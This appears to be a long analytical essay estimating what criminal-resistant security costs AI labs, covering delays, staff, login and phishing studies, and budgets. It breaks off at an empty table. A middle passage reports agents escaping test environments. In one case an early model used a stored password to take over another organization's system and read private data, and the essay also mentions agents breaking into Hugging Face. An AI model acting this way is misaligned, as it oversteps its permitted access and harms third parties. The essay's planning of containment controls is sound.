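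On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. He said its main purpose was to improve both the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. This announcement and Anthropic's statement to investors may describe the same decision, since the delays are similar in length and both concern the start of pre-training. They may also describe two consecutive delays totalling more than ten weeks. Anthropic gave investors only theft as the reason, while the essay also cites alignment, so security may account for less than the full six weeks.

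It is also unclear which attackers Anthropic had in mind. Baseline security may account for some of the delay, but there are good reasons to think stronger security accounts for much of it.

One is that Anthropic believed it already had the baseline. By its own account, it had protected its weights against most non-state attackers since May 2025, about eighteen months earlier. If so, it did not need a delay to reach that level again unless attackers had since improved so much that the old controls were no longer enough. They may have, because AI models now help attackers find flaws too.

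Another factor is the kind of model involved. In the November amendment, Anthropic warned that its future models may "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Under the 2025 version of the policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the current definition may carry different requirements. But a company that expects to build such a model would have reason to prepare for state attackers before training it.

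In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he compared the six-week delay with American companies' lead over Chinese ones. The delay is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the time a lab would lose to baseline security. A lab that starts early and defends only against criminals might lose no training time.

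Anthropic also may not have lost six weeks of useful work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether the company had finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. Another, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham after such a public statement. Both points are reasonable, and the accounts support part of the first, since a company that rents $5 billion of computing at short notice has other uses for the machines it had set aside. The main loss is that the next model arrives later, and Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could defer revenue and let competitors get ahead.

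Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise gives no sign that shareholders punish a lab for a delay of this length. But one day's price is weak evidence, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and other news may have moved its shares.

Delays set a lab back further as research speeds up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated after reviewing Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks in late 2025. A lab that expects this trend to continue has a reason to do slow security work early, when losing a week means losing less progress.

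### Engineers moved from other work

Anthropic also expanded its security staff by moving people from other jobs. In August 2026 it announced the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By November it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that it was then moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.

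That is probably more than 270 people, or about 5% of the workforce, which happens to be the same share as all security and security-adjacent staff in May 2025. The two figures should not be added together. Reliability work keeps the service running, and alignment work concerns the model's behaviour. Anthropic did not say how many people went to each task. If a third of them worked on preventing theft, that would be about 90 people.

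Transferring employees avoids the slow process of recruiting specialists, but the company loses the work those employees were doing. For senior leaders of training teams, that work may be worth far more than their pay. Transfers would also add staff faster than they add security expertise. A product engineer can remove passwords from code, install updates or build a better access system, but designing the defences and hunting for intruders still require experienced people.

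Some of the work in autumn 2026 was of this simpler kind. Amodei said that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that AI-driven searches were finding flaws on a similar scale across the industry. If each fix took one person an hour, the total would be about nine working years, and if each took a day, about 80. Claude may have done much of the work, and many of the flaws were probably minor. Even so, a lot of repair work seems to have built up at a company that had passed its audits and met its own standard a year and a half earlier.

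Anthropic was also replacing outside software packages with versions written in-house, again with Claude's help. This addresses the weakness that attackers used to reach Mistral and OpenAI in May 2026. Writing and maintaining packages in-house used to be far too expensive for most companies. If AI models make this affordable, they will lower that part of the cost of baseline security, though they also raise repair costs by finding more flaws.

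Some of the new measures look more ambitious than a defence against criminals requires. Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its research secrets as well as the model weights. Moving a project into such a cluster makes it harder to steal from, but probably also makes the researchers' work harder. Amodei did not estimate how much harder their work would be.

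### Preventing theft and containing AI agents

Much of what labs called security in 2026 was unrelated to theft. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, escaped the environments where developers were testing them. Containing agents is a different task from keeping out intruders, so labs should account for the two separately.

During cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, an error left the test environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had instructed that web access be off. An early version of one model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system. It then obtained more credentials, changed settings and read a person's private data. Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier environments it used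 for reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards. These interruptions belong to containment rather than theft prevention, because nobody had tried to steal anything from Anthropic.

OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 are harder to classify. The company had learned in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its next model, and that it had paused the internal work on it that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

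The break-in suggests that containment was the main reason. But a model that can hack at a critical level is also especially dangerous if stolen, so stronger access controls would help both to contain it and to prevent its theft. The two-week pause shows that a leading lab will stop work when its controls fall short, at least after a serious incident, but it can't be used to estimate how much money, staff or researcher time a criminal-resistant baseline takes.

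Sorted by purpose, few of the disclosed costs concern theft alone:

| Disclosed cost | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security and security-adjacent staff, May 2025 | 5.2% of employees | Mainly theft and ordinary company security |
| Anthropic's misuse classifiers | Close to 5% of running costs for some models | Misuse by customers |
| Late start of pre-training, in the prospectus | More than a month | Theft of weights and intellectual property |
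| Late start of pre-training, in Amodei's essay | At least six weeks | Theft and alignment |
| Engineers transferred in August 2026 | About 150 | Security, reliability and privacy |
| Employees transferred by and after November 2026 | Dozens, then more than 100 | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |
| OpenAI's pause of some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Mainly containment |

Some controls serve both baseline security and containment, and there is no strictly correct way to divide their cost. A limit on outbound data would slow a thief with a copy of the weights, and it would also have kept Anthropic's test model away from other people's systems. Removing stored passwords also helps against both. A workable rule is to count as baseline any control that a lab would need even if its models could do nothing on their own, and to count the rest as containment. The outbound limit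 is then a baseline cost, and minute-by-minute monitoring of agents is a containment cost. A lab that has already paid for containment will have part of the baseline in place.

### Comparing labs

Google and Meta have also reported since July 2026 that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Such reports help to show how often containment fails, but not how many people guard a company's weights, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's 5.2%.

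Even a published percentage for Google DeepMind or Meta's AI teams would be hard to compare with other labs' figures, because both belong to much larger companies. They can share their parent company's login systems, managed laptops and round-the-clock monitoring, so counting only the security staff inside the AI division would understate the staff that baseline security needs. A count for the whole company would include people who protect advertising systems and video platforms. An independent lab has to build or buy its own login systems, managed laptops and monitoring, so Anthropic's figure is the better guide for it.

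Anthropic has its own motives for what it discloses. Amodei wrote that he wants other labs to copy its practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He therefore has a reason to present Anthropic's sacrifices as real but bearable. Anthropic's prospectus has to reassure people buying shares, and thezvi thought it played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Other labs and investors would both be interested in how many hours a week researchers lose to security controls, but Anthropic left that figure out when it described the ASL-3 programme.

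## Measurements of the working time that security controls take

Without a figure from Anthropic, a lab budgeting for the working time that security controls take has to start from studies of other workplaces. Useful studies come from a US government institute, a university, Google and a large hospital system. They cover logging in and phishing training, which affect every employee, but not the stricter controls closest to the model weights.

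### Time spent logging in

In *Authentication Diary Study*, Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) asked volunteers at NIST to record each time they had to prove who they were over 24 hours. The 23 people who returned diaries in time recorded an average of 23 occasions each, including some badge checks and private logins. By adding up standard times for moving the mouse, recalling a password and typing it, the researchers estimated that logging in to an e-mail program took 14.77 seconds. *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, a companion paper by Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014), gives 10 seconds for a username and a password that met NIST's rules.

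At 10 to 15 seconds each, 23 logins take four to six minutes, or 0.8–1.2% of an eight-hour day. The count is somewhat high for computer logins because it includes showing a badge, which is quicker than typing a password. But the time per login is somewhat low because it assumes a practised user who makes no mistakes. In the diaries, 9.1% of the 528 recorded events went wrong, and half of those failures were due to mistyped passwords.

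The burden was lighter at Carnegie Mellon University, which added a second step to its password login in the 2016–17 academic year. Most people approved the login on their phones. *It's not actually that horrible* (Colnago, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) draws on records of more than a million login attempts by over 13,000 users, and on surveys of 1,251 people just before the deadline for employees to adopt the second step and 796 people three months after it. Users logged in with the second step about twice a day on average. Most university systems remembered them for eight hours, which they could extend to 30 days on their own devices.

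The study did not time these logins. If each took 30 seconds, including finding the phone, the total would be a minute a day, or 0.2% of working time. One student reported waiting about 90 seconds to enter a course website. Two such logins a day would take 0.6% of working time.

Counting logins is more reliable than asking employees how often they log in. In the second Carnegie Mellon survey, 47% said they used the new step a few times a month or less, yet the university's records showed that 54% of users averaged more than one attempt a day. Several NIST volunteers made the opposite mistake and logged in less often than they had expected. A lab can avoid both errors by using the login records it already has.

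Google's experience shows that stronger security can also save time. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, describes how the company gave more than 50,000 employees hardware keys, about two each. Over two days, the researchers compared how long employees took to log in with a password and either a key or a one-time code. Employees with keys were markedly faster. Most had a tiny key that stayed in the computer, so they only had to touch it. About 3% of logins with codes failed, while none with keys did.

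Google's support staff estimated that the change saved them thousands of hours a year. If the saving was 5,000 hours, that is six minutes for each of 50,000 employees, but a small IT team would notice it. The result is somewhat uncertain because Google's engineers were evaluating a device they had helped to design, and because a two-day sample over-represents people who log in often.

Accounts of the older system also differ. Lang and colleagues wrote that most employees who used codes had a USB device that typed the code for them, but Krebs on Security (2018) reported that employees relied on a phone app until 2017. The first account is more reliable because it comes from engineers with first-hand knowledge. The difference matters little to a lab, because keys also outperformed phone apps and text messages among Google's consumer users.

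Yubico, which makes security keys, says that Google has had no confirmed account takeovers since it introduced them at scale. Yubico has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible given how the keys work.

### Interruptions, lockouts and work that people avoid

The time spent typing a password doesn't include the disruption when a login fails or comes at a bad moment. Half the respondents in the second Carnegie Mellon survey said that the new login had interfered with a task, and 42% had been unable to reach their e-mail at some point. The most common problem was being too far from their phone or token. Only about 13% of those invited replied, and people with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

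The new login also made work for the university's help desk, accounting for about 24% of all tickets in the month of the deadline. Over the full study period, at least 36% of the login tickets were requests for tokens or help with enrolment, and 9% were about locked accounts. Much of the support work was therefore one-time setup, but a fast-growing lab would have to repeat part of it for every new employee.

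At NIST, computers locked after 15 minutes without input, and one volunteer described keeping a mental timer to touch the keyboard before then. Sasse and colleagues cite research finding that switching tasks can impair concentration for 20 to 30 minutes. If someone lost ten minutes of useful thought to one login a day, that would be 2% of the working day, more than all the typing for logins takes. The ten minutes are a guess, because nobody measured how often logins at NIST disrupted concentration.

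Login problems can delay work for far longer than logging in takes. One NIST employee put off signing a document for perhaps a week because they had forgotten a password. To reset it, they had to call during office hours, wait, and go downstairs to collect the new one. The delay also took up a secretary's time, because the secretary kept sending reminders.

Some employees avoided the controls by checking e-mail less often from home or by refusing an official laptop because its encrypted disk required a second login. They were then unreachable on business trips, and colleagues waited days for replies. One researcher said that the real burden was "these things that you just can't do", such as sharing software with people at other institutions, rather than the seconds spent typing. He had considered including someone from a university in a project but decided against it because of the trouble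 he expected. The institute may have lost a useful collaboration as a result, which a time log would not record.

### A formula for lost time

Most of these losses fit into a simple formula:

share of time lost = (prompts × time per prompt + requests × hours blocked per request) ÷ working hours

A prompt is any request to log in or confirm something, and its measured time should include the time needed to resume the interrupted task. Hours blocked are the hours of a wait when a person cannot do other useful work. If an approval takes a day but the researcher has another experiment to analyse, the researcher may lose almost no working time.

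Ten login prompts a day at ten seconds each take 500 seconds a week, or about 0.35% of a 40-hour week. One access request a month that blocks two hours of work takes 1.25% of a 160-hour month, more than three times as much time as the month's 200 logins.

| Assumption | Time lost in a 160-hour month | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten prompts a day, 10 seconds each | 33 minutes | 0.35% |
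| Ten prompts a day, 4 seconds each | 13 minutes | 0.14% |
| Ten prompts a day, 1 minute each with lost concentration | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2.1% |
| One request a month, 2 hours blocked | 2 hours | 1.25% |
| One request a month, 15 minutes blocked | 15 minutes | 0.16% |
| One request a week, 2 hours blocked | 8 hours | 5% |

The ranking depends on how much time each prompt takes, including the interruption. If it is more than 36 seconds, ten prompts a day take more time than the monthly request. Prompts at the start of a task probably stay well below that, but a screen lock in the middle of a task may not.

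If a lab cuts the wait for approval from two hours to 15 minutes, it saves about 1.1% of working time. That is three times what it would save by abolishing every ten-second prompt, and the lab still requires approval. It could shorten the wait by having several approvers on duty at any hour, or by letting researchers request access the day before they need it. The approver's time matters less, since five minutes a month is 0.05% of working time. But approvers with a long queue may stop reading the requests, and then the wait adds very little security.

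### The compliance budget

People also react to losing time, which the formula treats as constant. Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham explained this reaction using the idea of a compliance budget. In their argument, as quoted by Steves and colleagues, people will put only limited effort into security measures that do not obviously help their main work. The effort adds up across measures until it reaches a threshold, beyond which a person "no longer has the will to comply with official requirements".

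On this view, every control draws on the same limited patience. A researcher who has to make a pointless password change in the morning is more likely to ignore a useful rule about copying data in the afternoon. A lab could therefore improve security by dropping a control that does little, if the effort this frees goes to a better one.

The NIST interviews include many examples of behaviour consistent with such a threshold. Employees used the same password on several systems, kept passwords on paper, moved the mouse to stop the screen from locking, and joked about installing software to move it for them. They valued security and mostly did not think they were harming it. But such interviews cannot show where the threshold lies, or that the total burden, rather than one badly designed system, drove people to these habits.

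Other evidence fits the theory less well. At Carnegie Mellon, people who logged in more often did not have significantly worse opinions of the new login step, but those who used more devices or ran into more problems did. If every login used up some patience, more frequent logins should have worsened opinions. It seems more likely that people lose little goodwill when a login works and much more when it fails. Opinions are only a rough guide to compliance, though, and the university's employees could not skip the step.

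This suggests that the compliance budget matters most for rules that people can break. A researcher can, for example, leave a dataset on an unapproved server or ask a colleague to run a job under the colleague's account. When a system strictly enforces a control, such as a login screen, annoyed employees are more likely to avoid the task, as some did at NIST, or to press for an exemption.

People who complain about a control before it arrives probably exaggerate its burden. Before the Carnegie Mellon deadline, people who had not yet switched expected the login to be more difficult and annoying than those who had switched found it. Part of the gap may exist because people with a favourable view switched first. Twenty respondents also blamed the login for a risk of being locked out of their dormitory rooms, but the housing office explained that students needed it only to set up the door app.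 A lab's leaders have good reason to take complaints seriously, but also to check them before granting an exemption.

### Herley's argument, and controls that save time

A researcher who ignores a security rule may be making a sensible choice. The computer scientist Cormac Herley argued in 2009 that people often reject security advice rationally, because the time it takes from them can be worth more than the harm it prevents. In an organization, the comparison is between two products:

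people × hours each × value of an hour, against incidents prevented × loss per incident

At a lab with 1,000 employees, a security rule that takes each person one minute per working day uses about 4,000 hours a year, the working time of two full-time employees. If the rule prevents one incident every ten years, and that incident would take 3,000 hours to repair, it saves an average of 300 hours a year, for a net loss of about 3,700 hours.

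Phishing training is a good test of the argument because every employee has to take part and the benefit can be measured. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment with 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, the health system sent each employee one simulated phishing message a month, drawn from ten different lures. It randomly assigned employees to five groups. Employees in four of the groups saw one of four kinds of training page if they clicked the link, while those in the fifth saw only an error page.

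The trained groups' click rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The choice of lure mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. An attacker may need only one click, and in a lab of 400 people where 10% would fall for a given message, training with this effect would reduce the number of clicks from 40 to about 33.

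Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who received one but did not finish it. But those who chose to finish may have been more careful to begin with.

Sessions this short take almost no working time. The health system's mandatory annual course takes more. Assuming it lasts an hour, the 19,789 employees together spend about ten working years on it every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the course and how often they clicked. This result gives little support for repeating the course every year. Taking it once could still have a lasting benefit, which the study could not test because it had no group that had never been assigned the course.

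Herley's argument therefore looks strong against training, at least in this form, but it does not apply to controls that save time. Sasse and colleagues estimate that a password manager cuts a login from 10 seconds to about 4, which would save more than two minutes a day at 23 logins a day. Single sign-on removes some logins. Google's security keys were faster than the codes they replaced, and they also protect employees who click on a fake login page, even if they remember none of their training. Keys do not stop malware that arrives through a link, so they serve only part of the training's purpose.

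Whether a control saves time depends on what it replaces. A hardware key saves time when it replaces a typed code, but at a young lab that uses only passwords, it adds a touch to each login. The added time is small, because the keys that Google tested took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to respond, plus the time to reach for them.

Two-person approval and limits on outbound data save researchers no time, so a lab has to weigh the time they take against the harm they prevent. The theft of model weights could do enough harm to justify even several hours a month per researcher. But researchers lose those hours themselves, while the company and possibly the public would suffer most of the harm from a theft. It can therefore be rational for a researcher to evade a control even when it makes sense for the lab to enforce it.

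### How far office results apply to AI researchers

NIST's volunteers resemble AI researchers more closely than hospital staff do, since at least 16 of the 23 were researchers and 13 of those had a background in computer science. Researchers in any lab would recognize their problems with sharing files and software. Login times should also carry over well, because touching a security key takes as long at an AI lab as at a university. Measurements of passwords and tokens from 2014 probably overstate the burden of a modern login.

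Measurements of access requests apply less well to AI labs, because AI researchers share large computing clusters. Someone who has a six-hour slot on a cluster and waits two hours for permission to open the weights loses a third of the slot, and may then have to queue for another. This can set the experiment back by more than the two hours the researcher spent waiting. Shared computers also caused difficulty at Carnegie Mellon, where students using them in laboratories could not use the 30-day setting and had to repeat the second step. An AI lab can avoid much of this waiting by granting access for the whole slot when it schedules the job.

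Limits on transfer speed can also take up working time. At 100 megabits per second, moving 100 gigabytes out of the lab takes a little over two hours, though the researcher may lose no working time if the transfer runs overnight. The time lost depends mostly on where the lab puts the limit. A limit at the company's boundary doesn't slow traffic between its own clusters, while one around each guarded environment slows work that researchers do every day.

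Locked-down laptops cause trouble for anyone who needs unusual software. One NIST employee described waiting 15 minutes for a borrowed machine to start while 150 people waited for a presentation, which would total 37 hours of their time. He blamed the delay partly on security and partly on other faults. He also could not change the settings to stop the screen from locking. AI researchers install new software packages far more often than most office workers do. If one package a week needed a review that blocked an hour of work, a researcher would lose 2.5% of their working time. A store of packages that security staff have already checked would remove most of those waits.

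AI agents change both parts of the formula. An agent cannot touch a hardware key, so it needs its own credentials, preferably ones that expire quickly and give access only to what the task requires. If it asks a researcher for permission 30 times a day and each answer takes 30 seconds, the researcher loses 15 minutes, or about 3% of an eight-hour day. If the lab approves routine actions in advance, the agent rarely has to ask, but a stolen or misdirected agent can then do more damage before anyone notices. An agent that stops for permission at midnight may also sit idle until morning, which delays its work without taking any of the researcher's working time.

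Agents also produce more code for people to review. A researcher who does five ten-minute reviews a week loses 2% of working time. If agents triple the number of changes, that rises to 6%, unless a model reviews the routine ones, as Claude does at Anthropic. Although the compliance budget does not apply to agents, a blocked agent may also try to get around a control, as Anthropic's test model did when it used a stored password. A lab that relies on agents therefore needs controls that work whether or not people and agents cooperate.

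These figures for clusters, packages and agents are illustrations, since the four field studies measured only logins and training. A lab could replace them with its own within a few months. Its access system probably records when each request arrives and when someone grants it, and the lab could ask researchers at that point whether they had other work to do while they waited. To measure lost output as well, it could copy the phishing experiment's method by introducing a new control in half of its teams, chosen at random, and comparing how many experiments each half completes before extending the control to everyone. This kind of loss recurs every week, unlike the one-time delay to Anthropic's training run, so even a rough measurement would soon justify the effort.

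## A worked estimate for a small, a mid-sized and a large lab

The yearly cost of a criminal-resistant baseline is the sum of lost working time, security staff, tools and services, and one-off projects. With mid-range assumptions, it comes to about $25 million for a lab of 300 people, $125 million for one of 1,500 and $440 million for one of 5,300. The largest size is Anthropic's headcount in September 2026, and the other two labs are hypothetical. Most of the inputs are guesses with some evidence behind them, so the totals could easily be off by half.

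### Security staff and their pay

The calculation starts from Anthropic's 2025 estimate that 5–10% of employees would have to work in security and related roles. The assumed cost per person is $600,000 a year, with $400,000 and $1 million as alternatives.

| | 300 people | 1,500 people | 5,300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff at 5–10% | 15–30 | 75–150 | 265–530 |
| Yearly cost at $400,000 each | $6–12 million | $30–60 million | $106–212 million |
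| Yearly cost at $600,000 each | $9–18 million | $45–90 million | $159–318 million |
| Yearly cost at $1 million each | $15–30 million | $75–150 million | $265–530 million |

Using one percentage for all three labs is an assumption too. The only measured share, 5.2%, dates from May 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies just under 2,000 employees in September 2025 and probably fewer that May. At that size, 5.2% is a team of about 100 people at most, so the figure fits the mid-sized lab best. A lab of 5,300 probably needs a smaller share, because one login system or one set of alarm rules serves everybody.

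Job adverts show part of the cost per person. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* offered $300,000–405,000 a year plus equity, and its *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2026) offered $320,000. Other AI companies pay less. The median is $210,000 for 112 security engineering posts with published salaries on Fast AI Jobs, the jobs board that carried the second advert.

Assuming benefits, payroll taxes, equipment and office space add 25% to salary, an engineer earning $350,000 costs Anthropic about $440,000 a year in cash. A total of $600,000 leaves $160,000 a year for stock. An engineer on the median salary costs about $260,000 before stock, so $400,000 seems reasonable for a smaller lab that doesn't compete with Anthropic for every hire.

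For Anthropic, $600,000 is probably too low if stock is counted in full. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, in June 2026 the company still had $23.7 billion of expense to book for restricted stock units, which are shares promised to employees who stay, and expected to book it over an average of 2.1 years. That is roughly $11 billion a year, or $2.1 million for each of 5,300 employees.

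Security engineers probably receive less than the average grant, since leading researchers can command very large ones and some of the units went to people who are not employees. But an engineer with only a quarter of the average grant would still cost about $970,000 a year in total. Stock doesn't use cash from the security budget, so $600,000 is the better figure for judging whether a lab can pay its security staff, while $1 million is closer to what they cost Anthropic's shareholders.

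### Tools and outside services

Infosecurity Magazine reported that staff made up 37% of the average security budget in the 2026 IANS survey. If that share held at the three labs, dividing their staff costs by 0.37 would give total security budgets of $24–49 million for the small lab, $122–243 million for the mid-sized lab and $430–860 million for the large lab.

The large lab's security budget is 2.4–4.8% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense, which ran at $17.9 billion a year in the first half of 2026. That expense has since risen. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* puts it at $18.8 billion for the first nine months, including nearly $9.9 billion in the third quarter. At the third-quarter rate, the same security budget is 1.1–2.2% of the expense.

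These totals are probably too high, because dividing by 0.37 assumes that tools cost more when engineers do. Suppose a security employee at an ordinary company costs $200,000. The 37% share then implies another $340,000 per employee for tools, services and other spending. At $600,000 per employee, the same share implies more than $1 million.

Software prices don't depend on how much a lab pays its staff. *Visualizing Security Posture* (Stocchetti and Boell, 2026), a presentation on the cost of basic security, lists the usual bases for pricing security tools: the number of employees, users, workstations or IT administrators, and the volume of log data. A lab whose engineers earn three times as much as a retailer's still pays about the same for each laptop licence. Only the outside specialists it hires to test its systems are likely to charge more as pay rises.

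A better assumption is that a lab spends the usual $340,000 on tools for each security employee, whatever that employee earns. Staff and tools together then cost $14–28 million for the small lab, $71–141 million for the mid-sized one and $249–498 million for the large one.

Even this estimate may be too high. It comes to $17,000–34,000 of tools and services for every person in the lab, because labs employ several times as many security people per employee as ordinary companies do. Most of those security people don't need another set of licences. But training clusters can produce a lot of log data, and a lab has to build some tools that nobody sells.

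### Checks against revenue and computing

Ordinary budget ratios bracket the large lab's figure only very loosely. At the IANS average of 0.69% of revenue, Anthropic would spend about $240 million a year, just under the low end of the range for staff and tools. At 10.9% of all its computing expense, it would spend $1.95 billion a year, about four times the high end.

The second figure is so large mainly because it includes computing for work that few companies do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent only $2.4 billion of its first-half computing bill on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If only the computing for customers counts as IT, 10.9% comes to about $520 million a year, close to the high end of the estimate.

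That agreement is partly luck, and the revenue rule is no steadier, since it gives about $470 million at the third quarter's pace. The ratios can't correct the estimate by much, but they suggest that a few hundred million dollars a year, rather than $2 billion, is a sensible order of magnitude for a company of Anthropic's size.

### A check against the price of basic security

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit that publishes lists of security measures, has calculated the cost of implementing its most basic list. The list has 56 measures, such as keeping an inventory of machines, installing updates and backing up data, which an organization can implement with 16 kinds of tool and 10 written policies. Stocchetti, who works at CIS, and Boell say the list defends against over 70% of the techniques in the five leading types of attack.

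CIS's *The Cost of Cyber Defense* (2025) concludes that commercial versions of the tools should take less than 20% of the IT budget at an organization of any size. According to *The Price of Protection*, SecurityCareers.help's summary of the guide, the most expensive set of tools that CIS priced costs $38,124 a year for organizations of up to 10 people, $176,961 for 10 to 100 people and $1,446,187 for 100 to 999.

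These prices leave out most of the labour. CIS suggests $5,000 per person per year for the whole security budget, a figure that Stocchetti and Boell still used in 2026. This is a rule of thumb rather than a sum of actual costs. It comes from model company profiles, in which an organization with 999 employees has a security budget of up to $5 million. It gives annual budgets of $1.5 million for the small lab, $7.5 million for the mid-sized lab and $26.5 million for the large lab.

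The estimate for staff and tools is about nine to nineteen times CIS's $5,000 per employee. Pay for security staff makes up nearly two-thirds of the estimate, but tools and services alone come to three to seven times CIS's entire figure. Both are high because the estimate assumes that one in every ten or twenty employees works in security, and it adds $340,000 of tools and services for each of them. If the lab spent the entire $5,000 per employee on security staff who cost $600,000 each, it could employ one for every 120 employees, which is close to the share at ordinary companies.

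CIS's figure is a minimum for a lab. CIS presents its basic list as sufficient for small and medium-sized companies that don't face sophisticated attacks, and it has longer lists for companies with highly sensitive data. The basic list isn't meant to stop criminals who spend months on one target, and it leaves out the outbound limits and two-person approval that protect the weights. But a lab without the basic tools can buy them for a small fraction of its security payroll, so the price of software is a poor reason to go without them.

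### The fixed cost of a small lab

Security costs don't shrink in proportion to company size. Huntress' *Guide to Cybersecurity Budget Planning*, which comes from a vendor but relays IANS data, reports that security averages 26.1% of IT spending at companies with revenue under $50 million and 11.6% at those with $600 million to $1 billion.

Night-time monitoring takes up a larger share of the security team at a small lab than at a large one. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 4.2 staff before allowing for leave, so a lab needs five, who cost $3 million a year at $600,000 each. If security staff are 5% of headcount, those five are a third of the security team at a 300-person lab but less than 2% at a 5,300-person lab. Five staff also cover only one position, so the person on duty has nobody to help when an alarm turns out to be real.

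A small lab would do better to pay an outside company for round-the-clock monitoring. According to the summary of CIS's guide, outside providers charge organizations of 100 to 999 people between $208,000 and $1.8 million a year for services that can cover the entire basic list. That list includes keeping logs but not watching them around the clock, so monitoring needs a separate contract. Assuming that contract costs $1.8 million a year, the top of that range, it would still cost much less than five engineers. But the provider's staff can see into the lab's systems, and a thief who breaks into the provider may be able to as well. A lab can reduce this risk by giving the provider alarms and logs but no access to the weights.

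Counting roles gives a second estimate for the 300-person lab, independent of Anthropic's percentages. Suppose it needs these people (all assumed):

- one head of security
- two engineers for logins and access permissions
- three for the clusters and cloud accounts that hold the weights
- two for code and secrets
- two for laptops and updates
- one for audits, suppliers and customer questions

These eleven people cost $6.6 million. Tools at CIS's highest price, plus an assumed $1.8 million for outside monitoring (the same as before) and an assumed $1 million for testing, bring the total to about $11 million. If the lab replaced the monitoring provider with its own five-person night watch, it would employ 16 people on security and spend about $12 million.

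This is somewhat below the $14–28 million that the percentages give, so the low end of that range is more believable for a small lab. However, a team of eleven has no spare staff. If one of the two access engineers leaves, the lab loses half its knowledge of its permission system. The same eleven people would be 11% of a lab of 100, which suggests that a very small lab can't reach the baseline with 5% of its staff unless it outsources nearly everything.

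The effect of security spending on a lab's finances depends on its savings. A 300-person lab with $500 million in the bank and other spending of $250 million a year has enough money for 24 months without a security programme. A programme that costs $12 million a year shortens that to just under 23 months, and one that costs $28 million a year to about 21 and a half.

### Hiring needs when headcount doubles

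If headcount doubles in a year, the small lab has to hire 15–30 more security staff to keep them at 5–10% of headcount, the mid-sized lab 75–150 and the large one 265–530. Assuming 10% of the original security team also leaves during the year, the small lab has to hire another two or three people, the mid-sized lab 8–15 and the large one about 27–53.

Anthropic has been growing faster than that. To keep 5% of its staff in security through the year to September 2026, it would have had to expand the team from about 98 people to 265, a net gain of 14 a month. Keeping 10% in security would have required a net gain of 28 a month. In either case, nearly two-thirds of the team would have been there for less than a year. Anthropic's decision to move product engineers into security, reliability and privacy therefore looks like a practical way to fill jobs it could not have filled in time by hiring.

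Recruitment also takes up the security team's time. A team that doubles makes one hire for each existing member. Suppose each hire takes the team 50 hours of interviews, including those with rejected candidates, and 100 hours of training. Doubling then takes about 8% of the existing team's working year, mostly from the experienced engineers whom the lab can least spare.

Late hiring lowers the share quickly. If security recruits arrive some time after the growth that made them necessary, the share at a lab that doubles every year is:

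actual share = intended share × 0.5^(delay in years)

A lab that aims for 5% gets 4.2% with a three-month delay and 3.5% with a six-month delay. It can avoid this only by hiring for the headcount it expects, which means paying people before it needs them. If the mid-sized lab aims for 5% and starts six months early, it will have about 106 security staff when it would need only 75 at its current headcount, at an extra cost of roughly $19 million a year. That is small beside the lab's $900 million payroll, and finding 31 suitable people is probably a more serious obstacle.

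A team that doubles steadily over a year costs about 44% more that year than if it had stayed at its starting size, so growth raises the small lab's $9 million to $13 million.

### The price of lost working time

The cost of friction is easy to calculate once the percentage of working time lost to it is known. The yearly costs below assume the same $600,000 value for each person's time, with the equivalent number of full-time people in brackets.

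| Share of everyone's time | 300 people | 1,500 people | 5,300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
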